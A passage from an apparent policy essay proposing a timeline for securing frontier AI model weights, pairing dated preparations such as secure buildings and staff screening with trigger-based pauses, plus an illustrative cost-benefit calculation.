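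Lawfare calls such delays "adaptation buffers" and cautions that they provide time but no plan for using it. A company that hasn't chosen its building or ordered its chips can do little with a six-month delay.

### Dates for the slow work and triggers for the rest

Combining the two works better than either alone, and the SL5 Task Force's plan already does so in outline. A fuller plan for one company might look like this:

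| Work | When |
|---|---|
| Hybrid key establishment on links that carry weights | Immediately |
| Fewer copies, fewer people with access and better monitoring | During 2027 |
| Requests for chip features and choice of building sites | During 2027 |
| Staff screening and supplier checks in operation | By the end of 2028 |
| Secure buildings and suitable chips ready for use | By the end of 2028 or 2029 |
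| Clean installation, transfer of the weights and the strictest working rules | Within six months of a trigger |
| Pause in training, and deletion of models nobody needs | At once, if a trigger comes before the buildings and chips are ready |

The plan includes a clean installation because the triggers may come years after an attacker first got in.

Suppose, using invented figures, that doing the slow preparations early costs $1 billion. If a trigger comes and the company hasn't prepared, it must hold back its best model for an extra two and a half years, which costs it $5 billion. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of a trigger in that period is above 20%. A company that expects automated AI researchers by 2028, as OpenAI does, must think the chance is higher than that. This calculation also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

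The plan depends on the company being willing to pause if a trigger comes early. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a short pause. A pause of a year or more would be much harder for one company to maintain alone, so outside evaluators would need to confirm that a trigger had occurred, and competitors would need to follow the same rule.
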